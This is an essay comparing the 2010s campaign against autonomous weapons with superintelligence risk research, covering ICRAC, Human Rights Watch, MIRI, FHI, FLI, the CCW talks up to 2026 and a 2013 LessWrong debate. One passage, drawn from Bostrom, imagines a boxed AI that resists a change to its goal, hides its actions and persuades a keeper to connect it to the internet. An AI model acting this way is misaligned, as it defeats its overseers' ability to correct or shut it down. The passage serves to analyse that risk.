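# Superintelligence risk research and the campaign against autonomous weapons in the 2010s

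## The two groups and what each meant by control

During the 2010s two groups, working mostly apart, warned that machines could become dangerous. Human rights organisations, arms-control scholars and a few roboticists campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists studied superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They asked how people could keep such a system from ruining humanity's future, and wanted the technical work finished before anyone built one.

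Both groups talked about humans losing control of machines, but each meant something different by "control." Their quarrels are hard to follow without knowing which meaning a speaker had in mind.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The organised opposition began with four academics: the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosopher Peter Asaro, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the bioethicist Robert Sparrow. They had read one another's papers and met in Sheffield in September 2009, with one joining remotely. Autonomous weapons had been appearing in American military planning documents since the early 2000s, but Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recalled in *Armed military robots* (2013) that governments had held no international discussion of the ethical and humanitarian problems. The four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to start that discussion.

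ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) gives the campaigners' core claim: "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also argued that armed robots could make wars easier to start, and asked states to negotiate limits. Its agenda extended well beyond autonomy to include restrictions on the range and armament of remotely piloted aircraft, a ban on nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles, and a ban on robotic weapons in space.

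ICRAC's four academics could not run a treaty campaign, but groups that were able to run one soon contacted them. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British weapons-policy organisation, approached ICRAC early on. He had taken part in the efforts that produced international bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012 to ask how its concerns related to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That October the three organisations met in New York with IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, and agreed to form a coalition for a binding treaty.

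In November 2012, Human Rights Watch released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Its main claim was that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians, and would leave no one clearly accountable when civilians died. The report therefore called on governments to ban the weapons before any army fielded them.

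The coalition launched in London on 23 April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) reported over twenty member non-governmental organisations in ten countries. Human Rights Watch (2013) said at the launch that members had experience in robotics, aid work, human rights, disarmament and diplomacy, and that several had been central to the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The campaign asked for a comprehensive ban through an international treaty and national laws. This demand was narrower than ICRAC's because it did not cover remotely piloted drones, where a human still chooses the target.

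The campaign against autonomous weapons was aimed at governments, above all the diplomats who meet in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states that belong to the convention agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts on the subject the following May. That May, Sharkey announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014) that the committee had achieved the first part of its mission. The milestone was modest, since states had agreed only to talk, but it indicates how these campaigners measured progress.

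### The researchers on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the oldest organisation on the other side, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By the institute's own account, they meant to speed the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. The field now calls it alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later funded it, MIRI had for several years written mainly for the public and for intellectuals, but in 2013 it began to concentrate on highly theoretical work in mathematics and computer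 science.

MIRI's core claim in the 2010s was that people would eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves, that nobody knew how to give such machines safe goals, and that the mathematical work had to begin long before the machines were built. MIRI focused on research while the campaign against autonomous weapons sought a treaty, but that division no longer holds. MIRI has since given up hope that alignment research will finish in time. It now calls for a halt to AI development, and in 2025 it drafted an international agreement against building superintelligence prematurely.

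The subject gained a university base in the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. He recruited from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), after Oxford closed it in April 2024, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. According to Sandberg, the institute at first had only three salaried researchers besides its director and spent much of its time on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. In 2009, the year of the Sheffield meeting, Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014 and sold widely.

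In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to its intelligence rather than to muscle or teeth. By this argument, something more intelligent could displace humanity in the same way. The book goes on to suppose that engineers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Because that work includes AI research, the system could improve itself, and each improvement could make the next one easier. Bostrom called the resulting rapid improvement an intelligence explosion.

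High intelligence would not bring good intentions, because in Bostrom's view almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A great many goals, including dull ones, are also easier to reach with more resources and fewer people able to interfere. His best-known illustration is an AI that manages a factory, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that the system in such a story very competently pursues the flawed goal people gave it, rather than misunderstanding what they want.

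FHI's core claim was that an AI of this kind could cause an existential catastrophe without any human intending it, and that researchers should learn how to control it first. Sandberg says the institute concentrated on risks from AI systems themselves rather than from human malice, although in 2018 it also produced an influential report on malicious uses. Its researchers looked at ways of isolating an AI from the world, making it safe to interrupt, having it learn human values, and making it "corrigible", which means that it accepts correction. This work required training in mathematics or machine learning, and its main audiences were other researchers and donors. Many of the donors came from effective altruism, a movement whose members rank causes by how much good they expect a given effort to do, and which developed partly in the same Oxford circle. The sums were small; around 2015 Open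 Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the last to form and fits neither group neatly. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry names five founders: Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was already a major donor to MIRI. FLI's *Our history* places its founding and its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. FLI's core claim was that powerful technologies, above all AI, could threaten humanity's survival, but that people could still steer them towards a good outcome. Its aims were close to FHI's, but it also funded researchers, educated the public and lobbied the United Nations, Washington and the European Union. It worked on both superintelligence and autonomous weapons.

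### A commander's control and humanity's control

For the weapons campaigners, control was something a particular person had or lacked over a particular use of force. Boillot, writing for Article 36 in *Killer Robots* (2013) four days before the campaign's launch, argued that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase became the campaign's standard, which required a person to understand and decide each use of force, not just press a button. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum from Human Rights Watch and IHRC to CCW delegates, included the lack of such control in its definition of the weapons.

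In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the record of a House of Lords hearing, Moyes gave a practical account of what the standard requires. He said that an autonomous weapon's sensors determine exactly when and where it applies force, by matching what they detect to a stored target profile. The commander's control therefore depends on how well he or she can predict what will trigger the weapon. Prediction gets harder as the weapon covers a larger area, stays active longer or uses a more complicated profile. On this view, a commander can have adequate control over a missile-defence system that watches one patch of sky, even though it fires by itself, but not over a weapon that keeps learning new target profiles after launch.

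Bostrom's "control problem" is the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do. Humanity as a whole has or loses this control. Losing it means that humans can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, which could happen without a war or a weapon.

Each kind of control can fail while the other holds. A crude armed drone might circle over an area and dive at any radar matching the profile of an anti-aircraft battery. Sharkey raised this type of weapon with the same Lords committee and pointed out that the radar might be on a hospital roof. If the drone dives at the hospital, control over that use of force has failed, because nobody looked at the target and decided to attack it. But humanity still has control over AI, because the drone has no plans and cannot resist its owners, who can ground the rest of the fleet the next morning.

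Sharkey also described a real machine with a similar weakness, a sniper detector called REDOWL. It located gunfire by sound and could turn at once to shoot back, but ricochets would have set it off, and so might a friendly soldier returning fire. By his account, this was why nobody deployed it. Sharkey is a committed opponent of such weapons, and his evidence on this point was brief. If he is right, the case illustrates both halves of the distinction, since the machine could not be trusted with a single shot but people had no difficulty keeping it out of use.

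Developers might keep a highly capable AI with no weapons on an isolated computer, without robot arms or a network connection, and let it answer questions on a screen. They might then find a flaw in its goal and decide to change that goal. The system could work out that the change would stop it from pursuing its present goal, hide what it was doing, and persuade one of its keepers to connect it to the internet. Bostrom discussed this kind of escape through persuasion. If the developers could then neither correct the system nor shut it down, humanity would have lost control of it, even if every army in the world had a thoughtful officer deciding on every shot.

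In 2014 this was a thought experiment, and not everyone found it alarming. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepted that a superintelligence bent on exterminating people would probably succeed. But in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) denied that progress in AI was likely to produce one. He expected machines to gain the ability to plan and act in the world little by little, which would give people time to make them friendly. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. After the match, the losers made other plans, while someone switched Watson off. Agar's objection is about how likely superintelligence is, so it doesn't affect the distinction between the two kinds of control.

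The remedies do not substitute for each other either. A perfectly enforced ban on autonomous weapons would do nothing about the AI on the isolated computer. Solving alignment, at least in the narrow sense of making a system do what its developers intend, would not satisfy the campaign. A drone that reliably kills exactly the people its owners want dead is aligned with its owners, but it still kills without a human deciding on the attack.

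The two groups' similar language could hide these differences. In 2010 ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin, and 21 participants endorsed a statement that warned of a "loss of human control" over security, killing and warfare. The decisions they wanted to keep from machines ranged from killing one person to starting a war between states. They feared that governments would hand these decisions to machines and plead military necessity. A government can, in principle, take back a decision it has delegated, but in Bostrom's scenario the machine is able to prevent this.

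### Timeline, 2009 to 2020

- **2009:** Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow found ICRAC in September. Bostrom begins the book that leads to *Superintelligence*.
- **2012:** Human Rights Watch releases *Losing Humanity* in November.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches in April. In November the CCW states agree to discuss autonomous weapons.
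- **2014:** CCW experts hold their first meeting on the subject in May, the month in which FLI launches. Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** FLI brings AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in January. Two open letters appear during the year, one on research priorities for AI and one on autonomous weapons.
- **2017:** The short film *Slaughterbots* comes out.
- **2020:** An appeal asks effective altruists to take autonomous weapons seriously.

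## The campaign for a treaty and its distance from superintelligence

At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists gave delegates conflicting advice, and 87 countries commented. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took part from the sidelines. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts who photographed the meeting, described the campaign's case in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Campaigners had legal, moral and practical objections to machines killing people, none of which depended on machines becoming cleverer than people. They asked for meaningful human control over every targeting decision in war and policing.

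### The case put to governments

The legal argument began with distinction, the rule in international humanitarian law that attackers must tell combatants from civilians. Sharkey began writing about the weapons in the *Guardian* in 2007, and in 2008 he told reporters, "I can see no way that autonomous robots can deliver this for us."

He was still making the argument fifteen years later, before the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee of the House of Lords. In his example, US marines in Afghanistan had trapped some insurgents in an alley. The marines raised their guns, noticed that the men were carrying a coffin, took off their helmets and let them pass. Sharkey thought an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all. He added that a rule against shooting people with coffins would not help, because every insurgent would then carry one. The story is odd evidence on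 distinction, since the marines had correctly identified the men as insurgents. It better supports his wider claim that battlefields produce an endless number of situations that no programmer has foreseen.

In Sharkey's view, machine learning, in which software extracts statistical patterns from examples, does not remove the difficulty. A system may need millions of attempts to learn something, and nobody wants it to make them in a real war. Engineers therefore train it elsewhere and test it on new examples. This works for chess, where every game follows the same rules, but works badly for war, where the enemy is also trying to fool the machine. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies the obstacles to fielding such weapons, told the same hearing that he would paint his turret pink to defeat a system that recognised tanks by their grey turrets.

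Moyes had a different objection to software that sorts civilians from combatants. Whether a soldier may lawfully shoot someone depends on the circumstances, and no visible feature is enough to decide it. Even carrying a gun does not automatically make a person a lawful target. Software trained on data might treat skin colour, age or sex as the mark of a combatant. Moyes saw a precedent in the US drone programme, where he said officials might class men between 16 and 70 as military casualties because they died near a strike.

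Proportionality, the other main legal rule, forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with their military value. Someone has to weigh the two for a particular place and moment. Sharkey illustrated the problem with MANTIS, a German system that shoots down incoming mortar shells. He did not object to that use, but he said that, according to the manufacturer's small print, the system can also work out where a shell came from. An army could link it to a weapon that fires back at once, and then nobody would check whether the mortar stood in the middle of a village.

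The British government answered that existing law already dealt with this. Ministry of Defence witnesses had told the Lords committee that legal reviews of new weapons were one of the safeguards. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews. Sharkey favoured them but thought them almost impossible to apply to an autonomous weapon. He said testers can measure the energy of a bomb but have no formal method for finding out how an autonomous system will behave on a battlefield, least of all against other military systems. He also estimated that only about twelve states were able to conduct reviews, and Lord Browne, a member of the committee, said that only eight of some 174 signatories appeared to do so. Moyes added that reviewers compare a weapon with existing law, which does not specify how well users must understand a weapon or how tightly they must limit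 where and for how long it operates.

The campaign's argument about accountability follows from this. The laws of war impose duties on people, who answer for breaking them. Before an attack, a commander has to estimate the likely harm to civilians. Commanders who cannot predict what will trigger a weapon cannot make that estimate, and a court would struggle to blame them for a death nobody could have foreseen. Walker thought that weapons which keep learning would make matters worse. A commander might send out two identical machines, one behind a hill and one to the right flank. By the next day they would have learned from different experiences, and the commander might not know whether the one behind the hill had received its latest software update.

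All these objections concern weapons that make mistakes or surprise their users, but the argument from human dignity applies even to a weapon that hits the right person. Moyes told the Lords that there was "something fundamentally dehumanising" about reducing people to data and killing them without a human deciding to use force against that specific person. Sentry guns on the Korean border can already target people by themselves, although nobody uses them that way, and Moyes wanted to rule out that use. When Lord Hamilton asked whether he would hold to this if North Korea built an identical gun, Moyes said he would. He accepted that such a gun would be useful to an army, as antipersonnel landmines are. He said that states had nevertheless banned those mines, after rejecting proposals to make them acceptable with added technology.

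A government can reject the dignity argument more easily than the legal ones. The argument doesn't require showing that a machine will break an existing rule, but it relies on a moral judgement that officials may not share. They could reply that a missile launched by an officer hundreds of miles away shows its victim no more respect than an autonomous weapon does. Moyes described the line against antipersonnel systems as precautionary and social, and said it depended less on interpreting existing law than his other proposals did.

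The campaign turned these objections into a rule by calling for meaningful human control, which would leave many existing weapons legal. Moyes told the Lords that he did not want to prohibit every system that selects targets by sensor, only those that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people. The campaign had demanded a comprehensive ban at its launch, and some of its spokespeople still described the goal simply as a ban. Asaro's solution in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) was "Ban them." In 2026 the campaign was still asking for the two prohibitions Moyes had described, along with restrictions on other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

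### A warning about stupid machines

An autonomous weapon does not need to be intelligent. Moyes distinguished autonomous weapons from AI weapons, and a member of the House of Lords described the landmine, which has no software, as an autonomous weapon. Article 36, the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban, compared the new systems with existing munitions that fire when a sensor detects a target. It objected that weapons triggered by the presence of their victims can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians.

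The campaign warned the UN that armies might give life-and-death decisions to machines that understood too little of what was in front of them, while researchers on superintelligence feared machines that would understand nearly everything. In the alley in Afghanistan, a superintelligent system would presumably recognise a funeral, know what it meant to the mourners and anticipate the trick with the coffins. On Bostrom's argument, that understanding would only make the system harder to stop.

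Progress in AI therefore has opposite effects on the dangers described in the two warnings. Better technology reduces the danger from incompetent machines, so a general can reasonably propose waiting until they are good enough. But every improvement brings closer the danger from a very capable system with the wrong goal. A diplomat who heard both warnings might have been unsure whether the experts thought AI was too weak or too strong.

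### What happens when the weapons improve

Researchers concerned with superintelligence could object that the campaign judged autonomous weapons by the AI of its own day and ignored what would follow as AI became more capable. Rosert and Sauer, two German scholars of arms control, found a closely related weakness in the campaign's legal case. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they noted that the principle of distinction had served earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions well, and that opponents of autonomous weapons had adopted it too. But if the objection to a weapon is that it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, the weapon becomes acceptable once people believe that it can. An ordinary landmine could not recognise a child however much its pressure plate were improved, but software might learn to. In their article's subtitle, Rosert and Sauer urge campaigners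 to put human dignity first.

Sauer (2016) argued in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that the time had come for a ban on autonomous weapons. According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, IFSH's summary of a later article he wrote with Elvira Rosert, by 2020 the two thought that states could not ban autonomous weapons as a category, in the way they had banned other weapons. They preferred to require meaningful human control over the critical steps in targeting. Moyes's examples show the difficulty with a ban. The missile-defence systems he accepts and the sentry guns he rejects work in the same basic way, so a ban on the mechanism would cover both.

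The complaint is fair about the early legal argument. Sharkey's 2008 remark was a forecast of what robots would be able to do, and it could have proved wrong. A campaigner who relied on it alone would have had little answer to a government with a weapon that identified soldiers more reliably than its own troops did.

This criticism is less fair to the campaign as a whole. The argument from dignity does not weaken as weapons become more accurate. The argument from control does not weaken either, because the kinds of progress that worried Moyes would make a weapon harder for its operator to predict. When a member of the House of Lords asked him how rules could survive further changes in technology, he advised against writing any particular form of AI or computer into the law. He said the rules should state what a person must understand and be able to do, so that they would also apply to later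 technology. By 2023, at least, a leading campaigner had thought about more capable AI and had designed his proposals to account for it.

Moyes feared that more capable AI would leave operators unable to understand their weapons. This is a different problem from a system that works out its operators' intentions and resists them. A treaty along his lines would not prevent the second problem, but it could have a useful side effect. A system too advanced for its users to understand would fail his test, so armies that obeyed the treaty would have to keep it away from their weapons, whatever the drafters had thought about superintelligence.

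### Terminators and diplomats

Campaigners might have avoided discussing superintelligence because they did not believe in it, because it would have hurt their credibility with diplomats, or because they thought the weapons were more urgent. The evidence for the credibility motive is by far the strongest, although it comes from campaigners discussing films, not Bostrom.

Carpenter found that fear of ridicule delayed the campaign. When ICRAC asked humanitarian disarmament organisations for help, they refused because of the hype around the subject. They worried that people would dismiss it as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. ICRAC's founders instead remembered the organisations approaching them, but both accounts can be true if the refusals came first. The earliest statement on the weapons by a non-governmental organisation already defended against such dismissal,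 conceding that some people might see military robots as "science fiction".

The *Wall Street Journal* announced the May 2014 meeting as "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" and illustrated its report with a still from *RoboCop*, while Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. The films gave critics an easy way to dismiss the campaign. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who supported autonomous weapons, told the delegates that the coalition's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Another expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an objective view that would not demonise the weapons. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned either film when arguing on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction did so to discredit the coalition.

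Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, told Carpenter that the campaign called itself Stop Killer Robots because it was better to accept the insult, get science fiction out of the way and move on to the real world. The campaign used "killer robots" in material for the press and the public, who would understand it, and spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", distinction and proportionality to governments and military lawyers. Its mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said that the campaign had written "we're not talking about the Terminator" in its first press release and kept having to repeat it. She added that campaigners loved robots and did not want anyone to arm them.

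The campaign did not separate itself completely from science fiction. The bibliography of Carpenter's later article, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), lists two pieces by Wareham from 2014. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared on the campaign's website, and Human Rights Watch published "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" in the week before the Geneva meeting. Carpenter had suggested that newspaper editors were usually to blame for such headlines, but these two appeared on the organisations' own sites. Wareham was evidently willing to use science fiction to attract readers, even though she objected to it when it made the campaign look silly.

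The Terminator films are also about a military AI that turns on humanity, a crude popular version of loss of control. Campaigners anxious to avoid the films would have had good reason to avoid a philosopher's account of machines escaping human control as well. This is an inference, since none of the people Carpenter quotes mentions superintelligence.

Of the campaigners, Sharkey came closest to disbelief in superintelligence. When a member of the Lords committee told him that other witnesses had called AI just applied statistics, he did not object. He said that AI was at the moment governed by "statistical pattern recognition, which, trendily, is called machine learning", and that the word "learning" caused a lot of problems. He had a low opinion of the AI of 2023, but by saying "at the moment" he left the future open. Agar had stronger doubts about superintelligence, but he was not speaking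 for the campaign.

The third motive, priority for present harm, does not fit the campaign of 2013 as worded. Campaigners said they were responding to real developments in military robotics, but also that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet and that they wanted to keep it that way. Like the researchers on superintelligence, they were asking governments to act before anyone had built the thing they feared, and critics accused them of science fiction for it. Moyes argued for acting early because societies find it easier to reject a weapon before armies have adopted it and companies have invested in it. He did not rank autonomous weapons against any risk from superintelligence.

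Critics of the campaign thought that films made the public too frightened of autonomous weapons, but Walker, who had co-chaired the London committee of Human Rights Watch until shortly before the hearing, feared that they made the public too used to them. People who had seen such machines in *The Terminator* assumed that they already existed, he said, and found it easier to accept killing without human control. He also described Human Rights Watch's 2012 report as "rather pejoratively named".

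### Whether the name frightened the public

Both sides in the argument over science fiction assumed that it changed people's views of the weapons. Carpenter tested this with a national survey that researchers at the University of Massachusetts ran in May 2013. It asked Americans about deploying autonomous weapons and about the blockbuster films they had seen. Half of the respondents answered the film questions first, which would have made them think of killer machines before giving an opinion on real ones. Carpenter reported in 2014 that the order of the questions made no significant difference, and neither did having seen *The Terminator*. The label used for the weapons or for the movement against them made no difference either. People supported "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" about as much as one to stop killer robots.

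Kevin Young and Carpenter later published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* and summarised it for general readers in Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and again had half of them answer the film questions first. They found no significant effect from the "killer robots" label or the order of the questions across the whole sample, but found one among people who had watched a lot of science fiction. These viewers opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if they had answered the film questions first.

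The result counts against the charge that the campaign had frightened the public with a name. But with only about 500 people in each half of the sample, the survey could have missed a difference of several percentage points. A few survey questions also cannot reproduce the years of newspaper stories illustrated with Terminators that everyone in the sample had lived through. The researchers did not decide who watched science fiction, so something else about enthusiastic viewers may explain their opposition. The effect of question order on this group is more convincing because the researchers controlled the order.

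Asked to explain their views, most survey respondents who opposed the weapons gave moral reasons. They mentioned the importance of human ethical judgement, the need for someone to answer for mistakes and the possibility that a tyrant might use such machines. The first two are close to the arguments the campaign was making to governments.

But Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that support for the weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. The more recent *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* leaves the question unsettled, pointing out that experiments have mostly used American respondents and often involve attacks on terrorists, which may inflate approval. A government that wants to build such weapons would describe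 them as necessary, so the campaign could not count on keeping the majorities it had in 2013.

### From expert meetings to the 2026 conference

The CCW states held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. By then, as Sauer noted, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the open letter of July 2015, which the campaign welcomed. The convention's review conference, held about every five years, met in December 2016 but did not open negotiations on a treaty. Government experts kept meeting in Geneva, where campaigners screened *Slaughterbots* in 2017. In 2019, states agreed on non-binding principles affirming that international law applies to the weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

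The next review conference, in December 2021, sent the subject back to the experts. Russia, the United States and others had resisted binding limits, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what the law already required. A representative of the campaign called the conference a dead end and said the discussions would have to continue elsewhere.

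CCW states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Campaigners had a precedent for seeking a treaty elsewhere. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, supporters of a ban on landmines left the CCW after one failed attempt at the 1996 review conference, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions left after one in 2006. The opponents of autonomous weapons had stayed for two conference cycles over ten years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already told members in its *2020 Campaigners Kit* that earlier disarmament treaties were reducing suffering even though some major military powers had not signed them.

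That lesson may not fully apply to autonomous weapons. Inspectors can find and count landmines, and a country that gives them up can destroy its stock in public. But the Korean sentry gun would look the same whether or not a person approved each shot. States outside a treaty could keep autonomous weapons openly, and states that joined might struggle to prove they had none.

The campaign also turned to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote but cannot bind anyone. Two of the Assembly's 2025 disarmament votes concerned military AI more broadly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. States voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold further exchanges on AI in the military domain, and 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear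 weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed both. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but the CCW's seventh review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, did not produce one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)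 reported that around 100 countries had backed regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

The outcome is somewhat better for the campaign than the 2021 outcome. Before the conference, the government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether these would be binding. Under the new two-year mandate, they can develop the text and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

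Meanwhile, the weapons have come closer to what campaigners warned about. In 2021, experts assumed that humans made the final decision to attack. By 2023, Sharkey named Turkish and Russian drones whose makers advertised autonomous modes, although he admitted that he had no firm evidence of how they worked. Activists at the 2026 conference said that armed forces had already used drones able to strike independently, but only in a few cases.

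Tegmark of FLI sharply criticized the 2026 result. States had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year," he said, "while these weapons enable atrocities."

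## How superintelligence researchers and funders classed autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2015

While the campaign was preparing for Geneva, people who worried about superintelligence were deciding whether autonomous weapons belonged to their subject. They gave their reasons in a 2013 web forum argument and in funders' published reasoning and grants in 2015. Few denied that the weapons could do serious harm, but they mostly explained why they themselves should work on something else.

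### The 2013 discussion on LessWrong

LessWrong is a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and many of its members shared MIRI's concerns. In June 2013, about two months after the campaign's launch, one member posted *Near-Term Risk*, a response to a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez. Suarez had warned that lethal autonomy, a machine's ability to kill a person without a human deciding on that attack, would let a few people hold great power. He wanted laws against building such machines. He counted about 70 countries already developing remotely piloted drones, which he regarded as their forerunners.

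The post also argued that a would-be tyrant needs soldiers, who can refuse to obey. Even Hitler had to persuade people to follow him. The author could not imagine American soldiers suddenly deciding to help someone seize total power and murder all opponents, but an army of drones would do it without any risk of mutiny. The tyrant could also raise a drone army faster, since human soldiers take 18 years to grow up, and would not have to pay it a salary.

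The campaign's legal objections were about weapons that kill the wrong people or leave nobody accountable, whereas the obedience argument is about a weapon that does exactly what a tyrant wants. This is not loss of control in Bostrom's sense, because the tyrant stays in control.

Other members debated the argument. One pointed out that human soldiers commit torture and rape that nobody ordered, which a drone would not do, and that armies could log every order a drone received. This member wanted accountable drone warfare instead of a ban. Another replied that soldiers who commit atrocities usually see their victims as the enemy, and that a tyrant would find it harder to make them see their own countrymen that way. A third doubted that soldiers refuse as often as the author assumed, and claimed that 97 per cent of the men in one German police battalion under Hitler had been willing to shoot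 civilians. If soldiers refuse that rarely, their refusal is a weak protection under the kind of regime the author feared.

A more practical objection in the same discussion was that a drone that picks its own targets still needs people to fuel it, arm it and send it out, and they can refuse too. One participant cited figures of 168 support staff for a Predator drone and 100 for an F-16 fighter. Another answered that a Predator stays in the air much longer, so it needs fewer people per hour of flight. Either way, a tyrant in 2013 would have depended on a large ground staff. That dependence shrinks as armies automate maintenance and supply, so it delays the danger the author described but doesn't remove it.

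The author had found no organisation, "not even MIRI (I checked)", dedicated to preventing the political disasters that AI well short of AGI could cause. About six months earlier, the author had also searched the internet for writing on killer robots and the balance of power, without success. By then ICRAC was three years old and Human Rights Watch had just released *Losing Humanity*.

The choice of search terms explains some of this. The author was looking for allies but missed the organisations most likely to provide them, having searched for phrases such as "checks and balances" while the campaigners wrote mostly about distinction and accountability. Another member knew that researchers in machine ethics worked on such questions and spent more time on the laws of war than on tyranny at home. The author asked for links and said that earlier requests to other people had produced no leads.

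### Whether a drone counts as AI risk

Some participants agreed that armed drones were dangerous but disputed calling them an AI risk. One, who took the term to mean a risk from smarter-than-human AI, called this "a slight abuse of the term". This member thought the danger came from the power people had given the drones rather than from the drones' intelligence, and that even a stupid AI is dangerous if somebody connects it to nuclear warheads. Another was about to propose "weak AI risk" for such cases, then noticed that the post already drew the distinction. The author had removed the words "AI risk" from the post because they might lead people to ignore it.

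A third participant wanted to treat the two dangers as one. The participant saw the problem as any AI that had too much power over people without being "friendly", the forum's word for having goals compatible with human welfare. Whether the AI got that power by outsmarting people or by being given a gun mattered little. The post's author rejected this as well, insisting that lethal autonomy would give people too much power. The author was right about the obedient drones in the post. A drone that only carries out orders has no goals that could be friendly or unfriendly, so making AI friendly would not restrain the drone's owner.

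The participant who argued longest against the post agreed with its warning that future military technology could free rulers from needing anyone's approval, but asked why people on LessWrong should form opinions about it. The member argued that nobody there had special knowledge of military law or influence over it. Supporting an unusual cause would also make them less persuasive on other subjects, because people listen more to someone's one unconventional view when the rest are conventional. Campaigners likewise worried that films would hurt their credibility. Both groups had limited credibility to protect, which gave each a reason to avoid a second strange-sounding danger.

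The comment most relevant to the campaign began: "When killer robots are outlawed, only rogue nations will have massive drone armies." Other participants attributed it to "Eliezer", which on that forum meant Yudkowsky. Ideally, he wrote, drones that destroy other drones would have the advantage over drones that attack, because defence would then be easier than aggression. He could not see how this would happen, since an enemy could build machines to destroy the defenders. The next best outcome, he thought, was for drones to give guerrillas no special advantage and for the richest nation to clearly win. Another member explained that this was attractive because people who are certain to lose start fewer fights.

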